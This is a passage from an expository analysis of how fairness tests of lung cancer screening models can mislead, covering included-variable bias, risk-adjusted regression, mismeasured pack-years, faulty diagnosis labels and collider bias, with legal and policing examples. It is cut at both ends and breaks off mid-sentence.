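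Error rates add a further difficulty because a false positive rate covers only people without cancer, and smoking and dust affect who gets cancer. For example, heavy smokers who remain free of cancer may have had fewer other risks, so the factors can be related among people without cancer in ways that they are not among patients in general. Most causal definitions avoid this problem by comparing decisions for everyone, but then they do not measure a performance gap.

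Finally, a rule that blocks every unacceptable route can have bad results. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that when a policy is designed to satisfy common causal definitions of fairness, there is almost always an unconstrained policy that people with a wide range of preferences would all prefer. In their admissions example, the constrained policies lead to fewer graduates and less diversity. Their proof isn't about medicine, but a screening programme should check whether blocking certain routes would mean finding fewer cancers in the patients the rule is meant to protect.

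### Who should choose the factors

None of these methods determines which routes or factors are acceptable. According to *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), the choice depends on ethical standards and the context. The method in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) works with any choice, and the paper doesn't defend a particular one.

Medical researchers are the right people to determine whether a factor predicts or causes lung cancer, and doctors know which facts they need to decide on a scan. Neither group has special authority to say whether people who worked with dust should also accept more false alarms. Patients from the affected groups have a stronger claim to be heard on that question because they know how false alarms affect them. They may disagree with one another, and some may prefer extra scans to a higher chance of a missed cancer.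 Plečko and colleagues carried out their research with the Indigenous Data Network of Australia, which is one way of involving those affected.

Developers and hospitals benefit from a longer list of allowable factors, because it usually makes a model look fairer. They should therefore not have the final say on the list, and whoever does should settle it before seeing the results. If people still disagree, researchers can publish the gap under more than one list. For example, they could report PanCan2b's gap for people without a diploma without adjustment, after adjusting for age, and after adjusting for nodule diameter. Readers who reject either factor can then see how much the conclusion about fairness depends on it.

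## How adjusting for too much hides unfairness

The more factors researchers adjust for, the more gaps they can explain. But some factors explain a gap only because they are part of the rule that caused it. Holding such a factor constant removes the rule's effect from the comparison, so an unfair rule looks harmless. Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, calls this included-variable bias.

### The diploma at Duke Power

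Ayres uses *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case, to illustrate the problem. According to the Court's opinion, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. When the company gave up this policy in 1965, it began to require a high school diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas, hired before the company had any diploma requirement, continued to do their jobs satisfactorily. The Court ruled against Duke Power, which could not show that having a diploma was related to job performance.

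Suppose that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black workers had applied for better jobs, with diplomas in the same proportions as in the census, and that the company had promoted half of those with a diploma and nobody else. It would have promoted 170 white and 60 Black workers. A researcher who adjusted for the diploma would find no racial difference, because the promotion rate would be 50% for both races among workers with a diploma and zero for both among the rest. Ayres, quoted in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019), argues that this result would not be a defence for the company, because the question in the case was whether the diploma requirement itself shut Black workers out.

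Jung and colleagues compare this problem to redlining. Borrowers from minority neighbourhoods in the United States once could not get mortgages or federal loan insurance. An analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though neighbourhood was the means of discriminating.

Adjusting for the hospital can have the same effect in medicine. The racial gaps in AUROC that Lotfinia and colleagues found across all hospitals were no longer significant within the Boston hospital or within Stanford. Comparing patients within a hospital is a sensible way to test whether a model performs differently for Black and white patients there. But if a model worked badly at the hospitals that most Black patients use, the adjustment would hide the harm to them.

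The opposite mistake is omitted-variable bias, in which a researcher leaves out a relevant factor and sees unfairness where there is none, as in the earlier emphysema example. The same factor can lead to either mistake. Adjusting for postcode may hide unfairness because postcode can stand in for race, but leaving it out may discard legitimate information, such as how polluted the air is.

The disparate impact doctrine, which *Griggs* established, is now under attack in the United States. The Justice Department has issued an opinion against the federal employment guidelines (Hill, *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*, 2026), and the Education Department has dropped its own disparate impact rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The statistical problem does not depend on what the courts and the government decide.

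### An objection from kidney transplants

In *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation*, Bornholz and Heckman (2004) object to leaving out every factor that might hide unfairness if adjusted for. Ayres had criticised the US kidney allocation system, which gave priority to patients whose antigens (markers on the body's tissues) matched the donor's. More white patients had good matches, partly because relatively few donors were Black. Ayres argued that new anti-rejection drugs had made partial matches less important, and that researchers should adjust only for the closest matches.

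Bornholz and Heckman reply that a test omitting medically relevant factors can measure a disparity but can't show whether it is unjustified. How well a kidney matches is one such factor, because a well-matched kidney is likely to last longer. They even defend the diploma as a possible factor in transplant decisions, since patients have to follow complicated instructions after the operation and better-educated patients may find this easier.

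They are right that a factor's correlation with race is not enough reason to leave it out. But their defence of the diploma shows how easy it is to think of a medical reason for almost any factor. Even a sound reason justifies only a difference of a certain size. If education slightly improved the survival of transplanted kidneys, that would not justify refusing a transplant to everyone without a diploma.

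For such cases, Ayres proposes including the factor but capping its effect. Hutchins, in *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, describes an example from car loans. Lenders may reasonably charge more when an applicant's papers are incomplete, because such loans cost them more. But in the data, incomplete papers were associated with a price increase more than three times a reasonable estimate of the extra cost. Ayres would let incomplete papers explain only the part of the increase that the extra cost justifies. Jung and colleagues like the idea but note that such caps are hard to set and defend in practice.

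### Conditioning on a model's own inputs

A prediction model is also a rule, and its inputs correspond to the diploma, so the model automatically passes the fairness test when researchers condition on all of its inputs, whatever is wrong with it.

Suppose that the Brock model's weight for age, 0.0287 per year, is correct, but a developer enters twice that figure by mistake. Take a 60-year-old whose true risk and score are both 4%. An otherwise identical 70-year-old has a true risk of 5.3% but gets a score of 6.9%, which is above the 6% threshold for an early follow-up scan. If people without a diploma are older than graduates, the mistake will give them more needless scans. But the gap between the two groups will be zero among people of the same age with the same other inputs, so someone who made only that comparison would conclude that the model is fair, even though its weight for age is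 wrong.

This problem partly applies to PanCan2b, because nodule diameter, which explained most of its gap between people with and without a diploma, is one of its inputs. The model raised false alarms for most cancer-free people with a nodule over 6 mm and for few of the others, so its recommendations nearly matched a rule of following up every nodule over 6 mm. People with nodules in the same size range therefore mostly received the same recommendation, and comparing them left little room for a gap. Age is also an input but affects the score much less, so holding it constant left more room for a gap.

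Nodule diameter is a good medical reason for follow-up, so the verdict that PanCan2b's gap is fair may still be right. But adjusting for diameter would also have shrunk the gap if the model had given diameter far too much weight.

Sybil and Venkadesh21 have a harder time passing the test because they work from the scan itself. They can give very different scores to two people with nodules of the same diameter, so a gap can remain in the comparison. The test therefore favours crude models over more accurate ones. Among cancer-free people without a diploma, PanCan2b raised a false alarm for 64% and Venkadesh21 for 45%, yet Gaur and colleagues judged PanCan2b's gap fair and Venkadesh21's unfair.

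### A gap that pack-years explain

The same problem can arise with missed cancers. In the following invented example, a model detects 40% of the cancers in people with fewer than 30 pack-years of smoking and 80% of the cancers in heavier smokers, whichever group they belong to:

| | Group A: people | Group A: cancers | Group A: detected | Group B: people | Group B: cancers | Group B: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
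| Under 30 pack-years | 3,000 | 30 | 12 (40%) | 3,000 | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| 30 pack-years or more | 3,500 | 70 | 56 (80%) | 1,000 | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| All | 6,500 | 100 | 68 (68%) | 4,000 | 100 | 56 (56%) |

Overall sensitivity is 12 percentage points lower in group B than in group A, because 60% of group B's cancers are in lighter smokers, compared with 30% of group A's. Conditioning on pack-years removes the gap completely. Smoking is a well-established cause of lung cancer, so the gap is fair by the three-premise argument.

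But the table also shows that, at the same level of smoking, people in group B have twice the risk of people in group A. The risk is 2% in group B and 1% in group A among lighter smokers, and 4% and 2% among heavier smokers. A model that relies on pack-years and omits whatever causes this difference will underestimate the risk in group B. As in the asbestos example, the stricter test of Pfohl and colleagues would detect this problem, which a test of conditional separation would miss.

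Group B's lighter smokers have the same 2% risk as group A's heavier smokers, but the model detects only 40% of their cancers, compared with 80% for the heavier smokers in group A. Lower risk could justify flagging fewer lighter smokers within group A, but it can't justify this gap between the groups. To find the gap, a researcher has to compare people with equal risk instead of equal pack-years.

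### Adjusting for risk alone

Jung and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, which they call risk-adjusted regression. It uses every recorded factor, but only to the extent that the factor predicts the outcome that matters. They tested it on 2.2 million occasions between 2008 and 2011 when New York police stopped a pedestrian. Officers could frisk a person, meaning pat down their outer clothing, if they believed the person had a weapon. The method has three steps:

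1. Estimate each person's risk from all the recorded information, including race. Jung and colleagues trained a model on people whom officers had frisked in 2008 and 2009, then used it to estimate the chance that each person stopped in 2010 and 2011 had a weapon.
2. Compare how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated risk.
3. Work out how far the result could change if officers had acted on information that they did not record, such as a suspicious answer.

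The second step uses a regression with only two ingredients:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ*(*A*) + *g*(*μ*)

Here *p* is the probability of a frisk, *μ* is the estimated risk, *g* is a curve that the researchers fit to the data, and *θ*(*A*) is the remaining difference for group *A*, with white people as the baseline. If *θ* is zero, people with the same risk have the same chance of a frisk whatever their race.

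Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The size of the disparity depended on the adjustment:

| Adjustment | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 |
| All recorded factors | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | about 2 |

Adjusting for every recorded factor made most of the disparity disappear. Some of these factors, such as "furtive movements", were more common in the records of minority pedestrians but did little to predict whether a person had a weapon. If officers frisk people for a reason that doesn't predict weapons, adjusting for that reason hides its effect on the disparity, as adjusting for the diploma would have at Duke Power. Adjusting only for risk made the disparity larger than in the raw figures, because the white people officers stopped were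 more likely to have a weapon (2.7%, against 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic people).

For the third step, Jung and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor that could up to triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that could be more common in one race than another. Black and Hispanic people still had higher odds of a frisk than white people at equal risk. To check that tripling was enough, they created artificial data with a known disparity, deleted 20 important factors, and found that the resulting range still contained that disparity.

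A single number for the disparity can hide differences between risk levels. In the New York data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but high-risk Black people more often than high-risk Hispanic people. The group that fared worse overall depends on how a researcher averages over risk levels. A screening model could likewise raise too many false alarms for a group's low-risk members and miss too many cancers in its high-risk members.

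### Infra-marginality

A simpler approach is to look only at how the decisions turned out. The economist Gary Becker proposed such a test for lending. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has presumably demanded more of them. The equivalent in screening is to compare positive predictive values across groups.

Jung and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank lends to everyone whose chance is at least 90%. White borrowers then repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99%. The bank applied the same rule to everybody, but the difference in repayment rates looks like evidence of a double standard.

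A double standard would show up among applicants who only just qualify, but the repayment rate is an average over all borrowers, most of whom may be far above the threshold. This problem, called infra-marginality, also gives even the best possible model unequal error rates.

Grossman, Nyarko and Goel's *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* describes a judge who knows exactly how risky each defendant is, releases everyone at low risk and detains everyone at high risk. The judge's error rates still differ between two groups if one has more high-risk defendants. The judge can narrow this gap only by detaining some low-risk people or releasing some high-risk ones.

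Grossman and colleagues conclude that differences in error rates are a poor measure of disparate impact. They also oppose using them as a first warning, because people without statistical training would easily mistake them for proof. That seems too strict for medicine. The judge in their example knows everyone's risk, whereas the usual worry about a medical model is that its scores are wrong for some patients. A difference in error rates may be the first sign of this problem, though it isn't proof.

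### From decisions to error rates

Jung and colleagues study decisions, not errors, but at a given level of risk, a gap in one turns out to be a gap in the other. Let *μ* be the probability of cancer given everything recorded about a patient, including group membership and all of the model's inputs. Among patients with the same *μ*, the recorded information can't help to tell who has cancer, because any useful piece of it would already have changed *μ*. A model that works from this information must therefore flag the same share of those with cancer as of those without:

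*P*(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *μ*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *μ*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*D* = 1 | *μ*, *A* = *a*)

Among patients with that risk, the first term is sensitivity, the second is the false positive rate, and the third is the share the model flags. If two groups have equal decision rates at every level of risk, they also have equal error rates at every level.

A gap in overall error rates can then arise because the groups' risks are distributed differently, as with the judge's defendants, or because the model flags people in one group more often than people in the other who have the same risk. Risk adjustment counts only the second as a sign of unfairness. In the pack-year example, if smoking and group membership carry all the available information about risk, the second source is visible among people with a 2% risk. The groups can't be compared at 1% or 4%, because each of those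 levels has people from only one group.

A researcher who applies the method to a prediction model needs an estimate of risk separate from the model's score. The score is itself an estimate of risk, but using it as *μ* would make the adjusted gap zero by construction, because everyone with the same score gets the same recommendation at a common threshold. This problem, which did not arise with the police, is another form of conditioning on a model's inputs.

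A model is in one respect easier to study than a police officer, who may notice things that never reach the records. A researcher with access to all of a model's inputs has all the information the model used to make its recommendation. Sybil's input, however, is a whole CT scan. A risk estimate based only on age, smoking and nodule size would leave out much of what Sybil uses, so a difference that comes from real signs of disease in the scan could look unfair.

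Risk adjustment also treats the model's inputs as fixed. If those inputs predict disease poorly in one group, even the best risk estimates will be imprecise for that group, and the method will treat many of the resulting errors as unavoidable. Grossman and colleagues point out that US law may require a plaintiff to identify a better rule, which a risk-adjusted disparity doesn't do. They therefore looked for one using data from about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022. Searching everyone above a certain estimated risk would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. The comparable exercise in lung screening would be to look for another model or threshold that finds as many cancers but makes fewer errors in the group with the higher error rate.

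### The need for an unbiased risk estimate

With the method of Jung and colleagues, researchers adjust for a single number, the estimated risk, instead of debating which factors to allow. The conclusions depend on how accurate that estimate is. In New York, researchers could learn whether a person had a weapon only if an officer had frisked that person, so they had to assume that unfrisked people had the same risk as similar people who were frisked. The method's third step tests this assumption. Screening has a similar problem because doctors look harder for cancer in people with a positive scan.

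The estimate must also be reliable in each group. Gaur and colleagues' data, for instance, include only 28 scans with cancer from Black participants, too few to estimate how risk varies with age, smoking and nodule type in that group. Using the pattern from White participants instead would assume that the same features carry the same risk in both groups, which may be the question at issue.

A doctor may also have good reason to treat two people with the same risk differently. For example, finding a cancer helps a patient less if they are too frail for treatment. Jung and colleagues suggest adjusting for such factors separately. When they did this for the location of police stops, the disparity for Black people stayed at about 2, while the disparity for Hispanic people fell from 1.9 to 1.6. They acknowledge that every factor added can bring back included-variable bias. If frailty partly results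 from poor care, adjusting for it could hide some of the harm.

The most serious difficulty is that the records may be wrong about who had the outcome. Grossman and colleagues consider this possibility and calculate how much their results would change if the estimated risks were wrong. Suppose that in the pack-year example, doctors never diagnosed a random half of the cancers among group B's lighter smokers. The records would show 30 cancers in 3,000 people, the same 1% risk as for group A's lighter smokers, and the model's recorded sensitivity would be 40% for both. The gap at equal risk would disappear from the data, and the risk estimate would look well calibrated in each group because researchers would be checking it against the same faulty records.

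## Mismeasured risk factors, faulty labels and selected samples

The test can fail even when researchers have chosen the right risk factors, because the data may be flawed. A recorded risk factor may measure different things in different groups. The recorded outcome may be wrong more often in one group than in another. The patients in a study may also differ from those outside it.

### The same pack-years, different risk

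Someone who smokes half a pack a day for 50 years has the same number of pack-years as someone who smokes a pack a day for 25 years. Potter, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Pack-Year Smoking History*, argue that the number of years matters more for lung cancer than the number of cigarettes a day. Pack-years therefore understate the risk of people who smoke lightly for a long time, and in the United States many of these people are Black.

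Potter and colleagues used data from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited adults at community health centres in 12 southern states. Among participants who developed lung cancer, Black and white people had smoked for a similar number of years (medians of 43 and 45). But Black people had smoked 12 cigarettes a day and white people 20, so the median was 25 pack-years for Black people and 49 for white people.

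Several smaller studies had already found that the same amount of smoking carries different lung cancer risks in different ethnic groups. *Ethnic and Racial Differences in the Smoking-Related Risk of Lung Cancer* (Haiman, Stram and colleagues, 2006) provided much stronger evidence by following 183,813 people in the Multiethnic Cohort Study in Hawaii and Los Angeles. Among people who smoked up to 20 cigarettes a day, white people had about half the risk of African Americans who smoked the same amount. Above 30 cigarettes a day, the difference was not significant.

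The ASCO Post's *Multiethnic Cohort Study Update on Racial/Ethnic Differences in Lung Cancer Incidence* gives later estimates from the same cohort, based on 4,933 cancers. They are excess relative risks, so a value of 19 means that smokers have 20 times the risk of non-smokers:

| | 25 pack-years (10 cigarettes a day for 50 years) | 50 pack-years (20 cigarettes a day for 50 years) |
|---|---|---|
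| Native Hawaiians | 21.9 | 35.3 |
| African Americans | 19.1 | 31.7 |
| White people | 11.9 | 24.0 |
| Japanese Americans | 10.1 | 21.4 |
| Latinos | 8.0 | 20.0 |

One reason for the difference in lung cancer risk between Black and white smokers is that people take in different amounts of nicotine and carcinogens from each cigarette. *Tobacco biomarkers and genetic/epigenetic analysis to investigate ethnic/racial differences in lung cancer* (Murphy, Park and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies that measured nicotine and its breakdown products in smokers' urine. African Americans in the cohort smoked a median of 10 cigarettes a day and white people 20, yet African Americans had higher levels of nicotine products (44 against 36 nanomoles per millilitre) and about 50% more of a substance that the body makes from one of the carcinogens in tobacco. When researchers adjusted for nicotine uptake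 instead of cigarette counts, African Americans no longer had a higher risk than white people.

Nicotine uptake does not explain every difference in the table, since Native Hawaiians still had a much higher risk than Latinos after the adjustment. *Analysis of Lung Cancer Incidence in Non-Hispanic Black and White Americans* also finds that the part of the risk not due to smoking differs between Black and white people.

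### How a poor measure misleads the test

Researchers condition on pack-years to compare people with the same exposure to smoke. But if Black people take in more smoke per cigarette, this matches them with white people who had less exposure. That can make an unfair model look fair, as in the earlier invented example, where a model missed more cancers in group B and pack-years seemed to explain the gap.

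Conditioning on a mismeasured risk factor can also make an accurate model look unfair. Suppose a model detects smoke damage on a CT scan and correctly gives Black people higher scores than white people who report the same pack-years. More Black people without cancer will then exceed the threshold. A researcher who conditions on pack-years will find extra false alarms that look unfair, even though the model measured smoke exposure better than the questionnaire did.

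Even errors that are equally common in both groups can leave a false gap. In an earlier example, a model raised false alarms for 5% of cancer-free people with small nodules and 40% of those with large ones, and large nodules made up 20% of group A's and 50% of group B's. Suppose the model works from the scan and responds to the true size, but radiologists put one nodule in five into the wrong category. A researcher who conditions on the recorded size would find these false positive rates:

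| Recorded size | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 12% |
| Large | 22.5% | 33% |

The model treats both groups alike, yet gaps of 5 and 10.5 percentage points remain. They arise because nodules recorded as small are more often large in group B, and nodules recorded as large are more often small in group A. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that decision rules designed to equalise sensitivity or false positive rates generally stop doing so when only one group's features contain errors.

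To detect a problem like the one with pack-years, researchers can check whether people with the same recorded value have the same risk of disease in every group. The stricter test of Pfohl and colleagues does this.

### Who qualifies for a scan

The mismeasurement has affected who can get screened. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that issues national recommendations, based its 2013 criteria on NLST and used the same minimums of age 55 and 30 pack-years. Melinda Aldrich of Vanderbilt University told VUMC News that among smokers who developed lung cancer in the Southern Community Cohort, 32% of African Americans and 56% of white people had been eligible.

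In 2021, the task force lowered the minimum age to 50 and the minimum exposure to 20 pack-years, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Potter and colleagues calculated that 58% of Black people and 74% of white people with lung cancer in the same cohort would have qualified under the new criteria. Conditioning on those criteria would hide this gap completely.

Potter and colleagues proposed replacing 20 pack-years with 20 years of smoking. Blume, Aldrich and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing algorithmic bias in lung cancer screening eligibility*, used 52,667 people from the same cohort to test eight existing strategies and two new ones with different thresholds by race. In the table, sensitivity is the share of people with lung cancer who would have qualified for screening, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it who would have qualified:

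| Rule | Sensitivity: Black | Sensitivity: white | False positive rate: Black | False positive rate: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pack-years | 58% | 74% | 36% | 50% |
| 20 years of smoking | 85% | 82% | 71% | 62% |
| Thresholds by race | 71–73% | 72–74% | 49–50% | 50–53% |

The first two rows come from Potter and colleagues and the last from Blume and colleagues. Switching to years of smoking removes the gap in sensitivity but reverses the gap in false positives. Black people have a lower false-positive rate than white people under the pack-year rule but a higher one under the years-of-smoking rule, which makes most Black people in the cohort eligible. Potter and colleagues reply that many of the newly eligible people are at high risk and may develop cancer later. People who smoke up to ten cigarettes a day for many years are nearly 12 times as likely to die of lung cancer as people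 who have never smoked.

Blume and colleagues favour race-specific risk thresholds, which gave similar error rates in both groups. Leaving race out of a risk model or using one threshold for everyone did not remove the disparity. But a race-specific threshold corrects only crudely for a poor measure of exposure, because it makes the same allowance for a Black person who takes in little smoke per cigarette as for one who takes in a lot.

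Su and colleagues (2025), in *Eligibility and Prognostic Performance*, tested a longer minimum duration of 30 years on 105,261 people in the Multiethnic Cohort. Compared with the 2021 criteria, this rule raised eligibility from 21% to 30% among African Americans and from 16% to 25% among Latinos, and lowered it from 30% to 29% among white people. Sensitivity rose in every group, and specificity fell.

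However, equal eligibility is not necessarily fair. The table of excess risks shows that smoking raises Latinos' risk less than white people's at the same number of pack-years, so there may be a medical reason to screen a smaller share of Latinos. A risk model in the same study would have made 14% of Latinos and 31% of white people eligible. But it would have caught 60% of the cancers in Latinos, compared with 70% under the 30-year rule, so their lower average risk isn't enough to determine which approach serves them better.

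### What risk models add

Models can combine smoking with age, illness and family history instead of relying on a single cutoff. In *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the US*, Choi, Han and colleagues (2023) updated the PLCOm2012 model and applied it to the Multiethnic Cohort. They divided the number of people eligible for screening by the number who developed lung cancer within six years. If eligibility were proportional to risk, this ratio would be the same in every group.

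Under the 2021 criteria, the ratio was 9.5 for African Americans and 20.3 for white people, so white people had more than twice as many screening places for each cancer. With the updated model, the ratios were 15.9 and 18.4. The model also raised overall sensitivity from 58% to 67% at a similar specificity.

In the largest comparison so far, *Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models*, Feng, Guida and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 641,830 people from 12 US cohorts, all aged 50 to 80 with a history of smoking. For Black participants, 11 of the models predicted fewer than 75 cancers for every 100 that occurred. Fifteen of the 16 models also ranked Black participants by risk less accurately than white participants. According to IARC's summary, *Performance of lung cancer risk prediction models* (2026), the models' developers had used data mainly from white people.

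These errors didn't make the models worse than the simple criteria. Feng, Guida and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it selected as many people as the 2021 criteria. With every model, fewer people then had to be screened per cancer, on average, and this number differed less between groups. It was about 37 with PLCOm2012, compared with 55 under the criteria, according to epocrates' *Lung cancer risk models beat USPSTF criteria* (2026). But no strategy was best for eligibility, sensitivity and efficiency while also reducing racial differences, so the choice of measure affects which model looks fairest.

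Feng, Guida and colleagues support using race and ethnicity as predictors. Removing them can harm the patients it is meant to help. AuntMinnie's *Thoughtful data use should go into lung cancer screening eligibility* describes a study in which dropping race and ethnicity from another screening model reduced African Americans' eligibility. By contrast, the old kidney equation's adjustment for race delayed Black patients' treatment.

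A better measure of exposure might make race less necessary. A urine test can show how much nicotine a current smoker takes in, but it can't measure decades of past smoking and is of little use for someone who quit ten years ago. Murphy and colleagues discuss chemical marks on DNA as a possible record of past smoking. Until such tests are practical, recording cigarettes a day and years of smoking separately at least lets researchers condition on both.

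### Cost as a stand-in for illness

An error in the outcome is harder to detect than an error in a risk factor, because sensitivity, specificity and calibration are all measured against the outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example, a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

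The researchers compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the extra help. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The cause was unequal spending. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more. They had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits, which is consistent with poorer access to routine care. To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

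The program predicted cost well for both groups, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Someone who accepted cost as the outcome would have found little wrong, even after comparing Black and white patients with the same illnesses. The Black patients would have had lower scores, but they would also have cost less, so the lower scores would have looked accurate.

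Obermeyer and colleagues also used conditioning to find the problem, comparing patients with the same score. This worked because they had a second outcome, illness, that did not depend on spending.

### Why more conditioning doesn't reveal a faulty label

Undiagnosed disease can have the same effect in lung screening. In this invented example, all the patients have the same age, smoking history and nodule size. Doctors diagnose every cancer in group A but only 60% of those in group B:

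| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 100 | 100 |
| Cancers in the records | 100 | 60 |
| Recorded cancers that the model flags | 80 | 48 |
| Unrecorded cancers that the model flags | 0 | 8 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 56% |

The records show no gap, although the model misses more than twice as many cancers in group B. The eight people with unrecorded cancers whom the model flags are counted as false alarms. Dividing the patients further, for example by emphysema or family history, would not reveal the gap, because undiagnosed patients look healthy in the records of every subgroup.

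The same records could come from a hospital where only 60 people in group B had cancer and the model really did work equally well. No calculation from the records alone can distinguish the two hospitals. A researcher needs information from outside the records, or an assumption about how often doctors miss cancers in each group. The chest X-ray researchers faced the same problem.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this kind of mistake group-dependent error and gives other medical examples, such as using medical records to identify strokes. Statisticians have mostly studied errors that are equally common in every group, according to *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020).

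Faulty labels can also make a common response to a performance gap ineffective, namely collecting more data from the disadvantaged group. In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), the extra data didn't help when that group's labels were biased, and it sometimes made the model less fair. Even with fairly weak label bias, leaving the group out of the training data could be better than including it. More scans from Black patients might therefore improve a model such as Venkadesh21, but only if doctors have diagnosed those patients' cancers reliably.

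Giving a model more information about each patient can also make its predictions worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains this with models that predict arrests as a substitute for crime. If two people have identical arrest records, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but can worsen its predictions of crime.

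They prove that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people with the same values for the other features, that feature is associated with the true outcome in one direction and with the recorded outcome in the other. The proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in that feature. Researchers can check the association with the recorded outcome, but they usually need an assumption to determine the association with the true outcome.

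### Auditing labels

The most direct remedy is to check the labels against better evidence, and the check has to include people whose records show no disease. Zakkar and colleagues, who tested a lung cancer model in Chicago, had an oncologist verify the recorded cancers, but they assumed that patients without a diagnosis had no cancer if they had remained in contact with the hospital system. Verifying only the recorded cancers can catch false diagnoses but not missed ones. To find missed cancers, auditors could reread a random sample of undiagnosed patients' scans from each group or follow those patients for longer.

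Outside records help too. Potter and colleagues identified cancers through state cancer registries and the National Death Index, so a participant's cancer counted even if a different hospital had diagnosed it. Registries still miss undiagnosed cancers, although some will appear later as causes of death.

If an audit isn't possible, researchers can calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example above, suppose the model flags 20% of any unrecorded cancers in group B. If doctors had missed *u* cancers in addition to the 60 they recorded, the true sensitivity would be

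(48 + 0.2*u*) / (60 + *u*)

Twelve missed cancers would lower it to 70%, ten points below group A's. A researcher confident that doctors miss fewer than one in six cancers in group B can therefore rule out a ten-point gap.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) recommends sensitivity analysis of this kind when developers have to use a substitute for the outcome they care about. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) builds the relationship between the true and recorded outcomes into the model. This improves predictions when there is good prior knowledge about the errors, but when there is little, it mainly shows how much the predictions depend on guesses.

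### The people outside the trial

The NLST admitted only people aged 55 to 74 with at least 30 pack-years of smoking. In the Southern Community Cohort, Black people with lung cancer had a median of about 25 pack-years at diagnosis, so more than half would not have met the trial's smoking requirement. According to *Evaluation of USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Guidelines Among African American Adult Smokers*, African Americans made up only 4% of the study population behind the task force's original guidelines.

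PanCan2b, Sybil and Venkadesh21 were all tested for fairness on NLST scans, so the measured gaps are among heavy smokers, who are a minority of the Black people at risk. The trial included nobody who had smoked half a pack a day for 40 years, a history of 20 pack-years that now qualifies someone for screening in the United States.

The smoking rule also changes how participants' characteristics relate to one another. A person who smokes 20 cigarettes a day reaches 30 pack-years after 30 years. At 12 a day it takes 50 years, and at 10 a day it takes 60, so someone who started at 15 would be 75 and too old to enrol. The trial's lighter smokers must therefore have smoked for an unusually long time, even if lighter smokers in the general population don't smoke for longer than heavier smokers.

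This is an example of collider bias. A collider is a common effect of two factors, and conditioning on it can make unrelated factors seem related or distort a real relationship. Here the collider is admission to the trial, which depends on both how many cigarettes a person smokes a day and how many years they have smoked. In the policing example, the collider is the arrest record, which depends on both offending and policing.

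Collider bias can produce an apparently unfair gap that survives conditioning on every clinical factor. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people without cancer, all of the same age and with the same smoking history. In both groups, 20% have scarred lungs that make them cough. A model raises a false alarm for 50% of people with scars and 10% of people without them. People with good insurance all get a scan, while the others get one only if they cough. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have good insurance:

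| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 600 | 360 |
| Scanned people with scars | 200 (33%) | 200 (56%) |
| False alarms among scanned people | 140 (23%) | 116 (32%) |
| False positive rate if everyone had a scan | 18% | 18% |

Scars are equally common in the two groups overall, but not among the people who had scans. Comparing people with the same age and smoking history leaves a gap of nine points. Holding insurance constant as well would remove the gap, but researchers would have no reason to do so because insurance isn't a clinical risk factor.

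Whether the gap matters depends on where the hospital will use the model. If scanning continues in the same way, people in group B who have a scan really will get more false alarms, but the gap will disappear if a screening programme invites everyone.

### What remains valid after selection

Pfohl and colleagues work out which fairness properties carry over from a selected sample to the full population. Let *S* be 1 for people in the sample. For patients with the same features in the same group, the odds of disease in the sample are

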